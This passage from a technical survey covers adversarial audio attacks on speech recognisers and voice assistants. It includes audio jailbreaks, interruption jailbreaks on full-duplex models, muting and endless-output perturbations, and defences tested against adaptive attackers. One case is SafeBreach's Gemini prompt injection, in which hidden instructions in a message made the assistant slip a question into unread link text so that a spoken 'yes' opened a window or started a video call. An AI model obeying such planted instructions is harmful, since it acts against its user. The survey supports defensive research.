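The attack works on audio-language models, which take in the request and the added sound as one stretch of audio. With $u$ for the user's request, $x$ for an ordinary sound and $r$ for the response the attacker wants, the calculation is

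$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{u,\tau,h}\big[-\log p\big(r \mid u \,\Vert_\tau\, h*(x+\delta)\big)\big]$$

The symbol $\Vert_\tau$ means that the second sound follows the first after a gap of $\tau$, and $h$ is a simulated room. The average over many requests $u$ is essential because a sound that Chen and colleagues computed for a single request almost never worked on others. When they used several requests at each step, the sound produced the target response for at least 73% of new requests to the open model Qwen-Audio.

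The attacks in these tests tried to make the model give a fixed, rude refusal. If Nora asked an ordinary question, a successful attack would make the model swear at her and decline to answer. This is closer to a denial of service than to a typical jailbreak, and a fixed sentence is easier to produce than detailed harmful instructions.

The sound could be as short as half a second, and at that length most versions of the attack still had a 100% success rate for the rude refusal. Some versions hid the perturbation in music or sound effects. In a listening test with 30 people, about 90% of the answers for these versions reported no spoken instruction. Nora would hear music or birdsong after her question but would have no obvious reason to connect it with the refusal.

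#### How precise does the timing have to be?

Chen and colleagues built equipment that detected the end of a request and automatically played the attack sound an average of 25 milliseconds later. They computed the sound using random delays of up to 100 milliseconds, then tested it with delays from 0 to 100 milliseconds. On Qwen-Audio, the success rate stayed close to 100% across that range.

This range may be too short for a real conversation. A detector that reacts after 25 milliseconds can't distinguish the end of Nora's request from a pause before "at four". Chen and colleagues reply that modern detectors avoid this mistake by waiting for a longer silence, such as 500 milliseconds. But an attack that waits that long starts well outside the range they tested.

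The assistant may also begin to answer before the attack starts. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker can set their own detector to react at least as quickly as the assistant's, and that a late sound can still work because many modern models keep listening after they start to answer. The second argument is plausible for full-duplex models, but tests with gaps of up to 100 milliseconds provide little evidence for it.

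The paper also argues that users won't notice the extra delay, because the total wait is 0.9 to 1.9 seconds and other research found that users tolerate up to two. The upper figure should be 2.025 seconds, the sum of 1,500 milliseconds for the model, 25 for the detector and 500 for the sound. The difference is small, and people are used to slow replies, but there is less margin than the paper suggests.

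#### Over the air and on GPT-4o-Audio

In the over-the-air tests, one loudspeaker played the user's request, another played the attack, and a phone recorded both. The table shows the range across the eight open models Chen and colleagues used. The middle column gives the share of all attempts that produced the rude refusal, and the last column gives the share of requests where at least one of ten attempts produced it.

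| Distance | Successful attempts | Requests with at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 66% to 84% | 94% to 100% |
| 2 m | 40% to 68% | 40% to 92% |
| 3 m | 22% to 44% | 30% to 70% |

The middle column is more relevant to Nora's kitchen, because an attacker gets only one chance each time she speaks. When both loudspeakers were a metre from the phone but on the same side of it, the share of requests with at least one success on Qwen-Audio fell from 100% to 70%. The attack never worked over the air when the calculation left out simulated rooms, however loud the perturbation was.

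The team then tried sounds computed on the open models against OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, whose weights they didn't have. Depending on which open model they had used, between 13% and 34% of requests led to the rude refusal at least once in ten attempts. If each of those requests succeeded just once, even the highest figure would mean success in only 3.4% of single attempts. The sounds in this test included a voice audibly speaking the attacker's instruction, so Nora would have heard it, and the instruction itself may have caused some of the refusals.

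None of the attempts on GPT-4o-Audio succeeded when the attacker was the user and wanted harmful content. Safety training probably helped there, but it does little to protect against sounds that make a model unhelpful. The tests did not cover GPT-Live, which OpenAI has since introduced.

### Interrupting the answer

With a full-duplex model, an attacker can also speak while the model is answering. *DUPLEX JAIL* (Roh, Chandran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the timing of an interruption affects a jailbreak. The attacker is the user, who makes a harmful request and then plays a short recorded phrase. The phrase is ordinary speech, with no perturbation, worded as if the model had already agreed to answer.

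The researchers used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, two standard collections, and tested four open models. In the main attack, they played the phrase 0.5 or 1.0 seconds after the request ended. In another version, they monitored the text the model produced as it spoke and played the phrase as soon as a typical expression of refusal appeared. If none appeared, they didn't interrupt.

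Roh and colleagues tested whether any increase in harmful answers came from the words of the phrase rather than the interruption. They also played the same phrase immediately after the request and, in a separate test, after the model had finished its answer. The table gives the percentage of requests that led to a harmful answer, averaged over three runs, for the phrase that worked best on PersonaPlex.

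| Model and requests | No phrase | At end of request | After 0.5 s | After 1.0 s | On refusal | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex, AdvBench | 6.5 | 29.3 | 38.2 | 40.3 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| PersonaPlex-RL, AdvBench | 9.4 | 39.9 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 48.6 | 37.9 |
| FLM-Audio, AdvBench | 19.3 | 15.1 | 13.3 | 18.6 | 18.7 | 20.2 |
| BayLing-Duplex, AdvBench | 41.2 | 34.2 | 21.6 | 15.3 | – | 40.3 |
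| PersonaPlex, HarmBench | 11.0 | 19.5 | 25.7 | 20.5 | 22.2 | 23.7 |
| PersonaPlex-RL, HarmBench | 14.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 30.2 | 28.3 |
| FLM-Audio, HarmBench | 6.5 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| BayLing-Duplex, HarmBench | 31.3 | 20.0 | 13.7 | 8.8 | – | 25.7 |

On AdvBench, the phrase raised PersonaPlex's rate of harmful answers from 6.5% to 40.3% when it came after one second. The rate still reached 31.2% when the phrase came after the model had finished, so almost three-quarters of the increase didn't require an interruption. Interrupting the model added about nine percentage points for PersonaPlex and eleven for PersonaPlex-RL, a version with further training.

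The researchers had also chosen their phrases by testing candidates on PersonaPlex with AdvBench, which favours the attack in that combination. They did not use HarmBench to choose phrases, and the advantage of interrupting is much less clear on that benchmark. The attack's best result against PersonaPlex, at 0.5 seconds, was only two points above the result for speaking after the answer, and it varied by more than that between runs. PersonaPlex-RL did equally badly whether the phrase came on refusal or right at the end of the request.

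Interrupting alone doesn't weaken refusals. In the initial tests, several other phrases lowered PersonaPlex's rate of harmful answers, one of them to zero. At least for these models, the wording of an interruption affects refusals more than its timing.

The phrase in the table had little effect on FLM-Audio. A different phrase, played after 0.5 seconds, raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 19.3% to 29.6% on AdvBench and from 6.5% to 20.2% on HarmBench. In recordings without an attack, FLM-Audio was speaking at that moment in only about 5% of cases, so the phrase usually came before the answer began. When the phrase was played after one second, when the model would usually have been speaking, the increase disappeared. The attack therefore seems to work on this model only in the gap before it answers.

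BayLing-Duplex gave fewer harmful answers when interrupted, but that doesn't necessarily make it safer. The interruption may have stopped the model from speaking or cut its answer short, and a separate model judged only a transcript of the audible output. When the interrupting phrase came ten seconds after the request, the rate of harmful answers was close to normal.

The differences between models are also hard to interpret because their instructions differed. Roh and colleagues told both versions of PersonaPlex to refuse harmful requests, but they couldn't give FLM-Audio such an instruction, and BayLing-Duplex malfunctioned when given one. The measure covers the whole answer, so a harmful result doesn't prove that the model began to refuse and then complied. The team tested no commercial systems.

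### When does the sound reach the model?

Roh and colleagues ran open models, whereas GPT-Live runs on OpenAI's servers. Its replies reach the user late, which can make it seem to wait longer before speaking than it does. In tests by He and colleagues, which scored timing by when each system's audio reached the user's end of the connection, GPT-Live had the best score, 86%. Its server also reports when the model produced its speech, which was about 1.5 seconds earlier. After the researchers removed this delay, the score fell to 56%.

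A delay in the audio can make a system that interrupts the user seem to have waited. In the test with pauses, the user's sentence contained 1.5 seconds of silence, and a system passed if it didn't speak until the user had continued. If GPT-Live starts speaking 0.3 seconds into the silence but its voice arrives 1.8 seconds after the silence began, the user is already talking again and the system appears to pass. GPT-Live passed 23 of 30 such tests when measured at the user's end, but only two when measured by the server's clock.

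The test itself may have caused some of these early replies. The researchers had told the commercial systems to correct the user's grammar if asked, and GPT-Live sometimes interrupted with a correction nobody had requested. The connection also went through a proxy, which may have added delay. Only GPT-Live's server reports its clock, so the scores for GPT-Realtime and Gemini Live may contain a similar error of unknown size.

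How the delay affects an attacker depends on the cue they use. If they play a sound right after Nora stops talking, her voice and the sound travel from the same microphone to the server, so the gap between them stays about the same. If they wait until they hear the assistant's first word, the model may already be about 1.5 seconds further into its answer. That lag is longer than either fixed delay Roh and colleagues used in their main tests.

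A sound played right after Nora stops speaking may also come later in the exchange than the attacker intended, because the assistant may already be answering. In 21 of 30 tests with simple questions, GPT-Live began to answer 0.1 to 0.5 seconds before the user had finished, by the server's clock. Against such a model, AudioJailbreak's sound would often interrupt the answer, and its experiments did not cover that situation.

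### A "yes" to a question that nobody heard

An attacker can also arrange for Nora herself to say "yes" at the wrong moment. *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes how Or Yair, of the security company SafeBreach, found a way to do this with Google's Gemini voice assistant on Android.

The attack began with a message sent to Nora through WhatsApp, SMS or a similar app. If she asked Gemini to read her notifications, Gemini could follow instructions hidden in the message. An earlier technique used instructions to wait until the user said something harmless, such as "thanks", and then carry out an action. Google had blocked this, and Gemini refused every time Yair tried it.

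Yair noticed that Gemini would still open a connected window if it had asked whether to do so and the user had said "yes". He inferred from Gemini's behaviour, without access to its code, that a security check compared the user's reply with Gemini's last output. If he was right, the check had a gap, because Gemini's output included text that it displayed but didn't read aloud, such as the text of clickable links.

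The hidden instructions made Gemini put the question about the window in a link. Aloud, Gemini only apologised for an error and asked whether the user was still there. If Nora was driving and said "yes", she was answering the question she had heard, but the check matched her reply to the question on the screen, and the window opened.

In another version, Gemini asked the question aloud in a language the user didn't speak, then added a harmless question in English. Yair also combined the two versions, so that the foreign-language question appeared only in the link. Voice made these attacks easier because Gemini switched on the microphone whenever it asked a question, and people often use voice assistants when they can't look at a screen.

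In demonstrations, the same trick started a Zoom call that streamed the user's video. This required a web redirect, which ran on a server that Yair had set up for the test. The trick also made Gemini save a false name in its long-term memory and schedule a daily reading of the user's messages. SafeBreach gives no success rates for the finished attack, so it is unclear how reliably it worked.

SafeBreach reported the flaw to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, which detects malicious text, had mitigated the attacks. According to The Hacker News (2026), the change was on Google's servers, so users had nothing to install, and there is no evidence that anyone has used the technique in a real attack. Users can also stop Gemini from reading their notifications.

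The classifier has to recognise each malicious message, and an attacker can keep rewording it. SafeBreach recommends that developers track everything an assistant outputs, including text that the user may not notice. An assistant could, for example, accept a spoken "yes" only as an answer to a question it had just read aloud in the user's language.

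## Can a sound make an assistant fall silent or never stop talking?

An attacker can disable an assistant just by changing when the model stops producing output, without making it say or do anything in particular.

Whisper writes a transcript one token at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including an end token, which stands for no text. When the software picks the end token, it stops the model and returns the transcript so far. If the plumber's message is "running late, see you at five", the end token should be very unlikely until the model has written "five", and then very likely. Audio-language models end their answers the same way.

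The end token's probability depends on the sound, so an attacker can compute an adversarial perturbation that raises or lowers it. If the end token becomes the most probable token at the first step, the transcript is empty. If it stays improbable at every step, the model keeps writing even after there is nothing left to transcribe.

### A sound that mutes Whisper

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a short sound that would silence Whisper when an attacker put it in front of any recording. With $a$ for the sound and $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(J)}$ for a set of recordings, they solved

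$$\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{J} \log P\big(y_1=\text{end}\mid a\oplus x^{(j)}\big)$$

where $y_1$ is the first token of the transcript and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of audio. The sound is universal, like the perturbation that Neekhara and colleagues added to whole recordings in 2019, but it comes before the speech and doesn't have to line up with it. It lasted 0.64 seconds, and its amplitude was at most 2% of the maximum. The researchers expected it to sound like static, but they did not test it on listeners.

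Researchers used audiobook recordings to compute a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models, then tested each one on 2,939 other recordings from the same collection. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts came out empty, depending on the model. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The largest Whisper model was not among the eight.

The recordings that still produced a transcript under attack were mostly long. With the multilingual medium model, their transcripts averaged 43 words without the attack, compared with 17 for the other recordings. The attack still shortened these transcripts to about 25 words, mainly by making the model leave words out.

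The same sounds muted more than 92% of recordings from three other collections, which included talks and television broadcasts. They were less reliable when Whisper was translating speech into English. They still muted at least 94% of recordings in each of four languages with the smallest multilingual model, but only 10.5% of the French recordings and 50.7% of the German ones with the medium model.

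A sound computed to mute one size of Whisper never muted another size. Raina and colleagues explain that the end token has no sound, so each model represents it differently. An ordinary word like "zoo" does have a sound, and each model learns similar relations between it and other words. The researchers also computed a single sound for four English-only models at once. It muted the smallest and the largest more than 95% of the time, but never muted the two in between.

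In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) repeated the attack on two small Whisper models. At a quarter of the original amplitude, their sounds muted one model for 95% of recordings and the other for 80%. Neither sound ever muted the other model.

If someone muted the plumber's message, Nora would get an empty transcript and could play the message instead. Raina and colleagues point to a more serious use, getting hateful speech past a platform that checks only transcripts. They also suggest that people could use the sound to protect private recordings from automatic transcription. It is less useful for that purpose than AudioShield, which worked on recognisers that had not been used to compute it.

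An empty transcript might also reveal the attack. Whisper has a built-in check for recordings without speech, which never triggered in Raina and colleagues' tests. A platform could therefore flag any recording that seems to contain speech but produces no words. Raina and colleagues left detection to future work.

### Muting models that answer

*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests the same method on two audio-language models. A 0.64-second sound never muted Qwen2-Audio, but a 3.2-second one muted it for at least 99.9% of recordings. The researchers had computed the longer sound for transcription, but it also worked when they asked for a translation or the speaker's gender. However, Nora would be much more likely to notice three seconds of noise before a message than half a second.

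On IBM's Granite-Speech model, the result depended on how the software chose tokens. The 3.2-second sound muted 98.5% of recordings when the software took the most probable token at each step, but only 46% when it compared five candidate transcripts with a setting that favours longer ones. In some of the remaining cases, the model repeated phrases instead of falling silent.

Ma and colleagues also computed sounds meant to mute Qwen2-Audio only for certain speakers. One silenced 92.2% of recordings of women and 14.7% of recordings of men. Another silenced 85.4% of English recordings and none of the French ones. An operator might take longer to notice a transcription service that failed mainly for women than one that failed for everyone.

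A full-duplex model needs a different attack because it produces output all the time, and silence is part of that output. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, pushed a model similar to Moshi, an open full-duplex model, towards the tokens it uses for natural pauses. They kept the perturbation below the masking threshold of the user's speech. It silenced the model in 88.4% of trials, and in 11.2% after they had trained the model on audio with added noise. (AudioHijack can also leave a user without an answer, by making the model claim that it can't hear the audio.)

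All these muting attacks used the model's weights and delivered the audio as a file. In a live conversation, an attacker would have to play the Whisper sound just before Nora spoke, because Wong and Shen found that it worked best at the start of the recording.

### Keeping a recogniser writing

*SlothSpeech* (Haque, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses the opposite approach to make a recogniser run for longer. Its perturbation lowers the end token's probability throughout the transcript. At the last step, where the recogniser would normally choose the end token, it also raises the probability of the second most likely token. The attack doesn't apply to recognisers such as DeepSpeech, which output a fixed number of symbols for each second of audio.

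The researchers tested three recognisers with full knowledge of the weights. On audiobook recordings, Speech2Text normally wrote an average of 22 tokens. With the perturbation it wrote 1,001 every time, the maximum allowed, and the average time per recording rose from 0.2 to 8.7 seconds. Whisper was much more resistant, and its averages rose from 23 to 43 tokens and from 0.38 to 0.64 seconds. The "40 times" slowdown in the paper's abstract is therefore the result for the most vulnerable of the three models.

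Recognisers can also produce overly long transcripts without an attacker. In one of Haque and colleagues' collections, at least one unaltered recording made Speech2Text write 1,001 tokens. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) describes a test in which a small Whisper model inserted 51,797 words that nobody had said after researchers masked 30% of the audio. Of those words, 86% came from loops of repeated phrases. A very long transcript therefore doesn't prove that someone has tampered with the recording.

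### Long answers that are mostly silence

Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Never Stop Speaking*, extended the attack to audio-language models. They lowered the end token's probability most strongly towards the end of the answer, where the model is most likely to stop. They also optimised the recording to produce long answers while keeping its meaning the same. They changed only the parts of the recording with speech, where a listener is less likely to notice.

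The table shows the average number of tokens each model produced. The first three rows are Haque and colleagues' results on audiobooks, and the last three are Cheng and colleagues'.

| Model | Unaltered audio | Random noise | Attack | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech2Text | 22 | 22 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| Speech2Text2 | 24 | 29 | 153 or 430 | 1,001 |
| Whisper | 23 | 23 | 43 | 1,001 |
| LFM2.5-Audio | 198 | 206 | 942 | 1,024 |
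| Fun-Audio-Chat | 214 | 211 | 920 | 1,024 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 187 | 179 | 913 | 1,024 |

(Speech2Text2 has two results because the researchers limited the size of the perturbation in two different ways.)

Cheng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer reached the 1,024-token cap. This happened for 87% of recordings with LFM2.5-Audio, 84% with Fun-Audio-Chat and 83% with Qwen2-Audio. When they left out the part of the calculation that targets the end token, the success rate fell from 84% to 12%.

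A simple example shows how little the chance of stopping has to change. Suppose a model has the same chance $p$ of stopping at every token, and the software cuts it off after $N$ tokens. Its average output and the share of answers that reach the cap are

$$\text{average} = \frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p},\qquad \text{share at the cap} = (1-p)^N$$

With $N=1{,}024$ and $p=0.5\%$, the average answer is about 199 tokens long, and fewer than 1% of answers reach the cap. If $p$ falls to 0.017%, the average rises to about 940 tokens and 84% of answers reach the cap. These figures are close to the measured ones, although a real model's chance of stopping isn't constant.

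The results also depend heavily on the cap. Without one, the average in the example at $p=0.017\%$ would be about 5,900 tokens. The experiments don't show how long the real models would have continued.

The words of the answer stayed much the same, and most of the extra output was silence with scattered fragments of speech, so "never stop speaking" is a slightly misleading description of the result. Nora would hear her answer and then very little. If her assistant listened only between answers, it might not respond to her until it reached the cap.

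### What would it cost the operator?

Peak memory rose modestly, from 8.9 to 10.8 gigabytes on LFM2.5-Audio and from 20.3 to 21.9 on Fun-Audio-Chat. Much of the memory holds the model's weights, which don't grow with the answer. (The paper's text gives Fun-Audio-Chat's normal figure as 17.3, but its table gives 20.3, which fits the result for random noise.)

Computing time is probably the larger problem, but Cheng and colleagues did not report it. In the SlothSpeech experiments, Speech2Text produced 45 times as many tokens and took 40 times as long. If time grows with length similarly here, answering each altered recording would take four to five times as long.

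The attacker also uses computing power, because computing one perturbation takes up to 200 rounds and the model has to generate an answer in each. An attacker would therefore have to send the same file many times before the operator used more computing power processing it than the attacker had used to make it.

The attack is much weaker without the weights. When Cheng and colleagues computed perturbations on one model and tested them on the other two, only 7% to 13% of answers reached the cap. If 10% of answers grew from 200 tokens to 1,024 and the rest stayed at 200, the average would rise only to about 280. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless take their result as evidence that the attack is feasible in practice.

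A user who wants to waste an operator's resources can more simply ask for something that takes a long answer. For comparison, Cheng and colleagues also tried two attacks designed for text models, which use laborious requests instead of perturbations. On LFM2.5-Audio and Fun-Audio-Chat, these produced answers averaging 496 to 608 tokens, much shorter than those from the main attack but much longer than a transferred perturbation would probably produce. None of these papers tested a commercial assistant.

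### Limits on output

A cap on the number of tokens firmly limits the damage a single request can do. Both teams that prolonged output used a cap, but only to keep their experiments manageable. Haque and colleagues halved theirs in some tests because the longer output was overloading their graphics hardware. Neither team compared different caps as a defence.

A low cap also cuts off ordinary answers. In the example above, a cap of 300 tokens would hold the attacked model to an average of about 290, but it would cut short 22% of normal answers.

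A recogniser's cap on output length can depend on the length of the recording, because people can say only so many words per second. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) used such a cap in tests on impaired speech, without an attacker. With a fixed cap of 200 tokens, Whisper could repeat itself on recordings averaging 2.4 seconds, and its character error rate was 104%. Scaling the cap to the recording's length, blocking repeated phrases and searching over several candidate transcripts together lowered the rate by 26 percentage points. A cap based on recording length would suit an assistant's replies less well, because a user can ask for a long story in five words.

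Whisper's standard software checks for improbable or repetitive text, but these checks don't seem very reliable. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026), a classifier that used them to find invented text had an F1 score of 23.6%, a measure that combines the share of invented transcripts it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), vLLM, a common program for running models, doesn't offer the checks, so some operators don't have them.

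A timeout ends a request that takes too long, however many tokens it has produced. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) recommends such limits on time and energy. Software could also end an answer after several seconds of silence, which should work well against Cheng and colleagues' attack because most of the extra output is silent. An attacker might then make the model produce speech instead. Neither Haque and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues tested timeouts or silence detection.

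Researchers have also tried retraining the model, as Shamsaie and Modarressi did, and altering the incoming audio, as two other teams did. MP3 compression weakened Cheng and colleagues' attack, as did random noise once it was about as strong as the perturbation. Wong and Shen weakened the muting attack on the smallest Whisper model by filtering out the highest frequencies, but a form of compression common in telephony made no difference. Neither team tested perturbations designed to survive these changes to the audio.

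## Which defences hold against an attacker who knows about them?

An attacker who expects MP3 compression can design a perturbation that survives it, as Carlini and Wagner did. An attack that takes the defence into account is called adaptive.

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) describes an adaptive attacker as someone who knows part or all of the defence and adjusts the attack to it. The best speech defences haven't stopped such attackers completely, but some have forced them to make much louder changes to the audio.

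Testing a defence on attack audio made for an unprotected recogniser shows little about whether the defence will stop an attacker who knows about it. Such audio often only just works, so almost any change to it breaks the attack. Hussain and colleagues give the example of a detector that transcribed the first part of a recording separately and compared the result with the start of the full transcript. The two usually matched for ordinary speech but not for attack audio. Other researchers then took the shortened recordings into account when computing new attack audio, which fooled the detector every time with very little extra noise.

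### Attacking the defence and the model together

Some defences change the audio with a function $g$ before the recogniser $f$ processes it. An adaptive attacker treats $f(g(x))$ as a single model and computes its gradient with respect to the waveform $x$.

Some defences make this gradient hard to calculate. If $g$ rounds the samples, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can still apply the rounding to get the output, but calculate the gradient as if rounding had left the audio unchanged. If $g$ adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over several draws of the noise, as Yakura and Sakuma did over rooms. An attack that skips these adjustments may fail even though the model is still vulnerable.

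The quality of an adaptive test therefore depends on the effort that goes into the attack. The developers of most defences for speech ran these tests themselves, and a failed attack doesn't rule out a better one. (Kassis and Hengartner's altered voice clones, and Roy and colleagues' ultrasonic commands with added noise, tested other kinds of detector in a similar way.)

### Comparing two transcripts

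WaveGuard transcribes a recording twice, once as it is and once after changing it slightly. If the transcripts differ too much, it reports an attack. For example, a perturbation made a recogniser output "hey google" when the speaker had said "this is no place for you". After a small change to the audio, the recogniser output the speaker's actual words.

Hussain and colleagues tried five ways of changing the audio. The three simple ones are reducing the sampling rate, rounding the samples and filtering out some frequencies. The fourth reduces the recording to a coarse spectrogram, then estimates a new waveform from it. The fifth, linear predictive coding, roughly models the speaker's vocal tract by describing each sample as a weighted sum of earlier ones, then rebuilds the speech from that model.

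To get past WaveGuard, an attacker needs both transcripts to contain the target sentence $t$. The researchers therefore added a second recogniser loss to Carlini and Wagner's calculation:

$$\min_\delta\ c\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\ell(x+\delta,t)+\ell(g(x+\delta),t)$$

They tested this on DeepSpeech with 100 clips and an attacked version of each, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The table compares the results with those for Carlini and Wagner's original attack. The last column gives the perturbation's peak relative to the recording's.

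| Change to the audio | Accuracy, old attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack | Level of adaptive perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate | 100% | 50% | −32.7 dB |
| Rounding | 98.5% | 50% | −36.7 dB |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 50% | −44.1 dB |
| Rebuilding from a spectrogram | 100% | 95.5% | −29.4 dB |
| Rebuilding from a spectrogram, louder attack | – | 50% | −15.1 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 86% | −29.4 dB |
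| Linear predictive coding, louder attack | – | 50% | −16.7 dB |

Without WaveGuard, the attack needed a perturbation at −45.3 dB. The attacker therefore had to make the perturbation only about 1 dB louder to get past filtering, even though filtering had caught nearly all the old samples. The two rebuilding methods were much harder to beat because they discard most of the detail that can conceal a perturbation. To get past them, the attacker had to raise the perturbation's peak from about 0.5% of the recording's peak to 15% or more, which a listener would probably notice.

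WaveGuard can run on an existing recogniser without retraining it, but it has to transcribe everything twice. Rebuilding the audio from a spectrogram took another 0.57 seconds per clip on an ordinary processor.

### Removing what people can't hear

Dompteur is also meant to force the attacker to make audible changes, by filtering out inaudible sound before the recogniser processes it. Eisenhofer and colleagues also tested stricter filters, which removed everything less than a margin $\Phi$ above the hearing threshold, including some audible sound.

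The adaptive attacker knew the filter and ignored any part of the gradient that the filter would remove. The attacker tried to get 50 speech clips transcribed as "send secret financial report". For each clip, the researchers kept the quietest successful attack, and the table shows the results. They averaged the signal-to-noise ratio over short segments. A negative ratio means the perturbation had more power than the speech.

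| Filter | Successful attacks | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| $\Phi$ = 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| $\Phi$ = 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| $\Phi$ = 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| $\Phi$ = 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| $\Phi$ = 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

Removing only inaudible sound didn't prevent any of the attacks, but it made them noisier. The paper's headline figure of 24.33 dB of added noise is the difference between the first row and the 12 dB row, where only two attacks succeeded.

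The filter made the recogniser moderately less accurate for ordinary users. Its word error rate on clean speech rose from 5.90% without the filter to 6.10% with a margin of 0 dB and 7.83% with a margin of 14 dB. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend a margin of at least 12 dB against an attacker who knows the weights, and suggest that a smaller one might be enough against attacks played over the air.

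People may hear an attack without becoming suspicious, especially if it sounds like room echo, as AudioHijack's does.

### Cleaning the audio or training on attacks

Instead of filtering the sound by a fixed rule, a defender can use a model that has learned what clean speech sounds like. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, did this with AudioPure. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic audio by removing a little of the noise at a time. AudioPure first adds noise to the incoming recording $x$:

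$$x' = \sqrt{a}\,x+\sqrt{1-a}\,z$$

Here $z$ is random noise, and $a$ is slightly less than 1. The noise drowns out the perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes both.

Adversarial training changes the recogniser instead. At each training step, the developer computes a perturbation that makes the current model do badly, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that it does better:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

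Wu and colleagues compared the two on recordings of single spoken digits. The attacker knew the whole system, including the diffusion model, and tried to make it output any wrong digit. The table gives the percentage of digits each system still recognised. In the third column, the attacker could change each sample only slightly, and in the fourth, the total size of the change was limited. The last column is for a black-box attack.

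| Defence | No attack | Limit per sample | Limit on total | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Smoothing the waveform | 100 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 71 | 65 | 92 |
| AudioPure | 97 | 84 | 84 | 86 |

Four other simple changes to the audio, including filters, did no better than smoothing. Adversarial training worked less well when the limit was on the attack's total change to the audio, because the model had trained on attacks with a limit on the change to each sample. But it did better than the other defences, including AudioPure, against the black-box attack.

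AudioPure also has to add the right amount of noise. With its usual three steps of noise, it recognised 89% of digits under a short attack, but only 53% when the perturbation could be eight times as large. Five steps raised accuracy against the larger perturbation to 69%, but lowered it against the short attack to 84%. With too much noise, the diffusion model can no longer recover the original word.

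These results may not carry over to a full speech recogniser. Choosing among ten digits is much easier than transcribing "unlock the back door at four", where an error in one word can change the command. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) mentions a later method, WavePurifier, that cleans longer recordings. It also notes that cleaning designed to preserve words may not suit a spoofing detector, which relies on subtle traces of synthesis. According to *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026), another method cleans speech for speaker verification with better sound quality, but takes longer and needs a large collection of attack audio for training.

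Adversarial training is difficult for speech recognisers because it needs new perturbations throughout training, and strong attacks on recognisers take a long time to compute. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) mention an earlier attempt that used a single-step attack to save time, but training on such attacks gives much weaker protection.

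### A guarantee, and what it costs

Even a good adaptive test can't rule out a stronger attack. Randomised smoothing can do so for small changes. The system makes many copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, and chooses the label that the classifier $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+n)=c\big),\qquad n\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

If the noise is much larger than the perturbation, the noisy copies of the original and of the altered recording are almost indistinguishable, so the vote should come out the same. Cohen and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in 2019. If the winning label gets a share $p$ of the votes, no perturbation with a total size $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ below

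$$R=\sigma\,q(p)$$

can change the result. Here $q(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=90\%$, $q(p)$ is about 1.28 and $R$ is 0.64.

Wu and colleagues combined smoothing with AudioPure and estimated $p$ from 100,000 noisy copies of each clip. With $\sigma=0.5$, the system recognised only 45% of digits even without an attack, and it could guarantee the correct answer for 40% of digits against any perturbation of size 0.25. In a one-second clip of 16,000 samples, that is equivalent to changing every sample by about 0.002, since $0.002\times\sqrt{16{,}000}\approx0.25$. AudioPure without smoothing recognised 84% of digits in the table above, where the attacker could use almost exactly the same total, but that result doesn't guarantee the correct answer against other attacks of that size.

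*Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) notes that the guarantee applies only to this measure of total size, though smoothing also worked well when its tests limited the change in other ways. A burglar who plays a clear command makes a much larger change than the guarantee covers, so it does not protect Nora from him.

A recogniser that outputs sentences needs a different way of voting. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts, so no sentence won a majority. They used a program called ROVER to line up the transcripts and vote on each word separately. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of vote, so its guarantee no longer applies.

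The word-by-word vote still made smoothing much more practical. At one noise level, DeepSpeech2's word error rate on clean recordings rose from 9.7% to 63%. Further training on noisy speech cut it to 16%, and a vote among 16 transcripts cut it to 12%. In adaptive tests, attackers needed perturbations ten times larger to make the best system output even part of the target sentence. The system has to transcribe each recording 16 times, which could be expensive for a busy voice service.

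### Defences tried on AudioHijack

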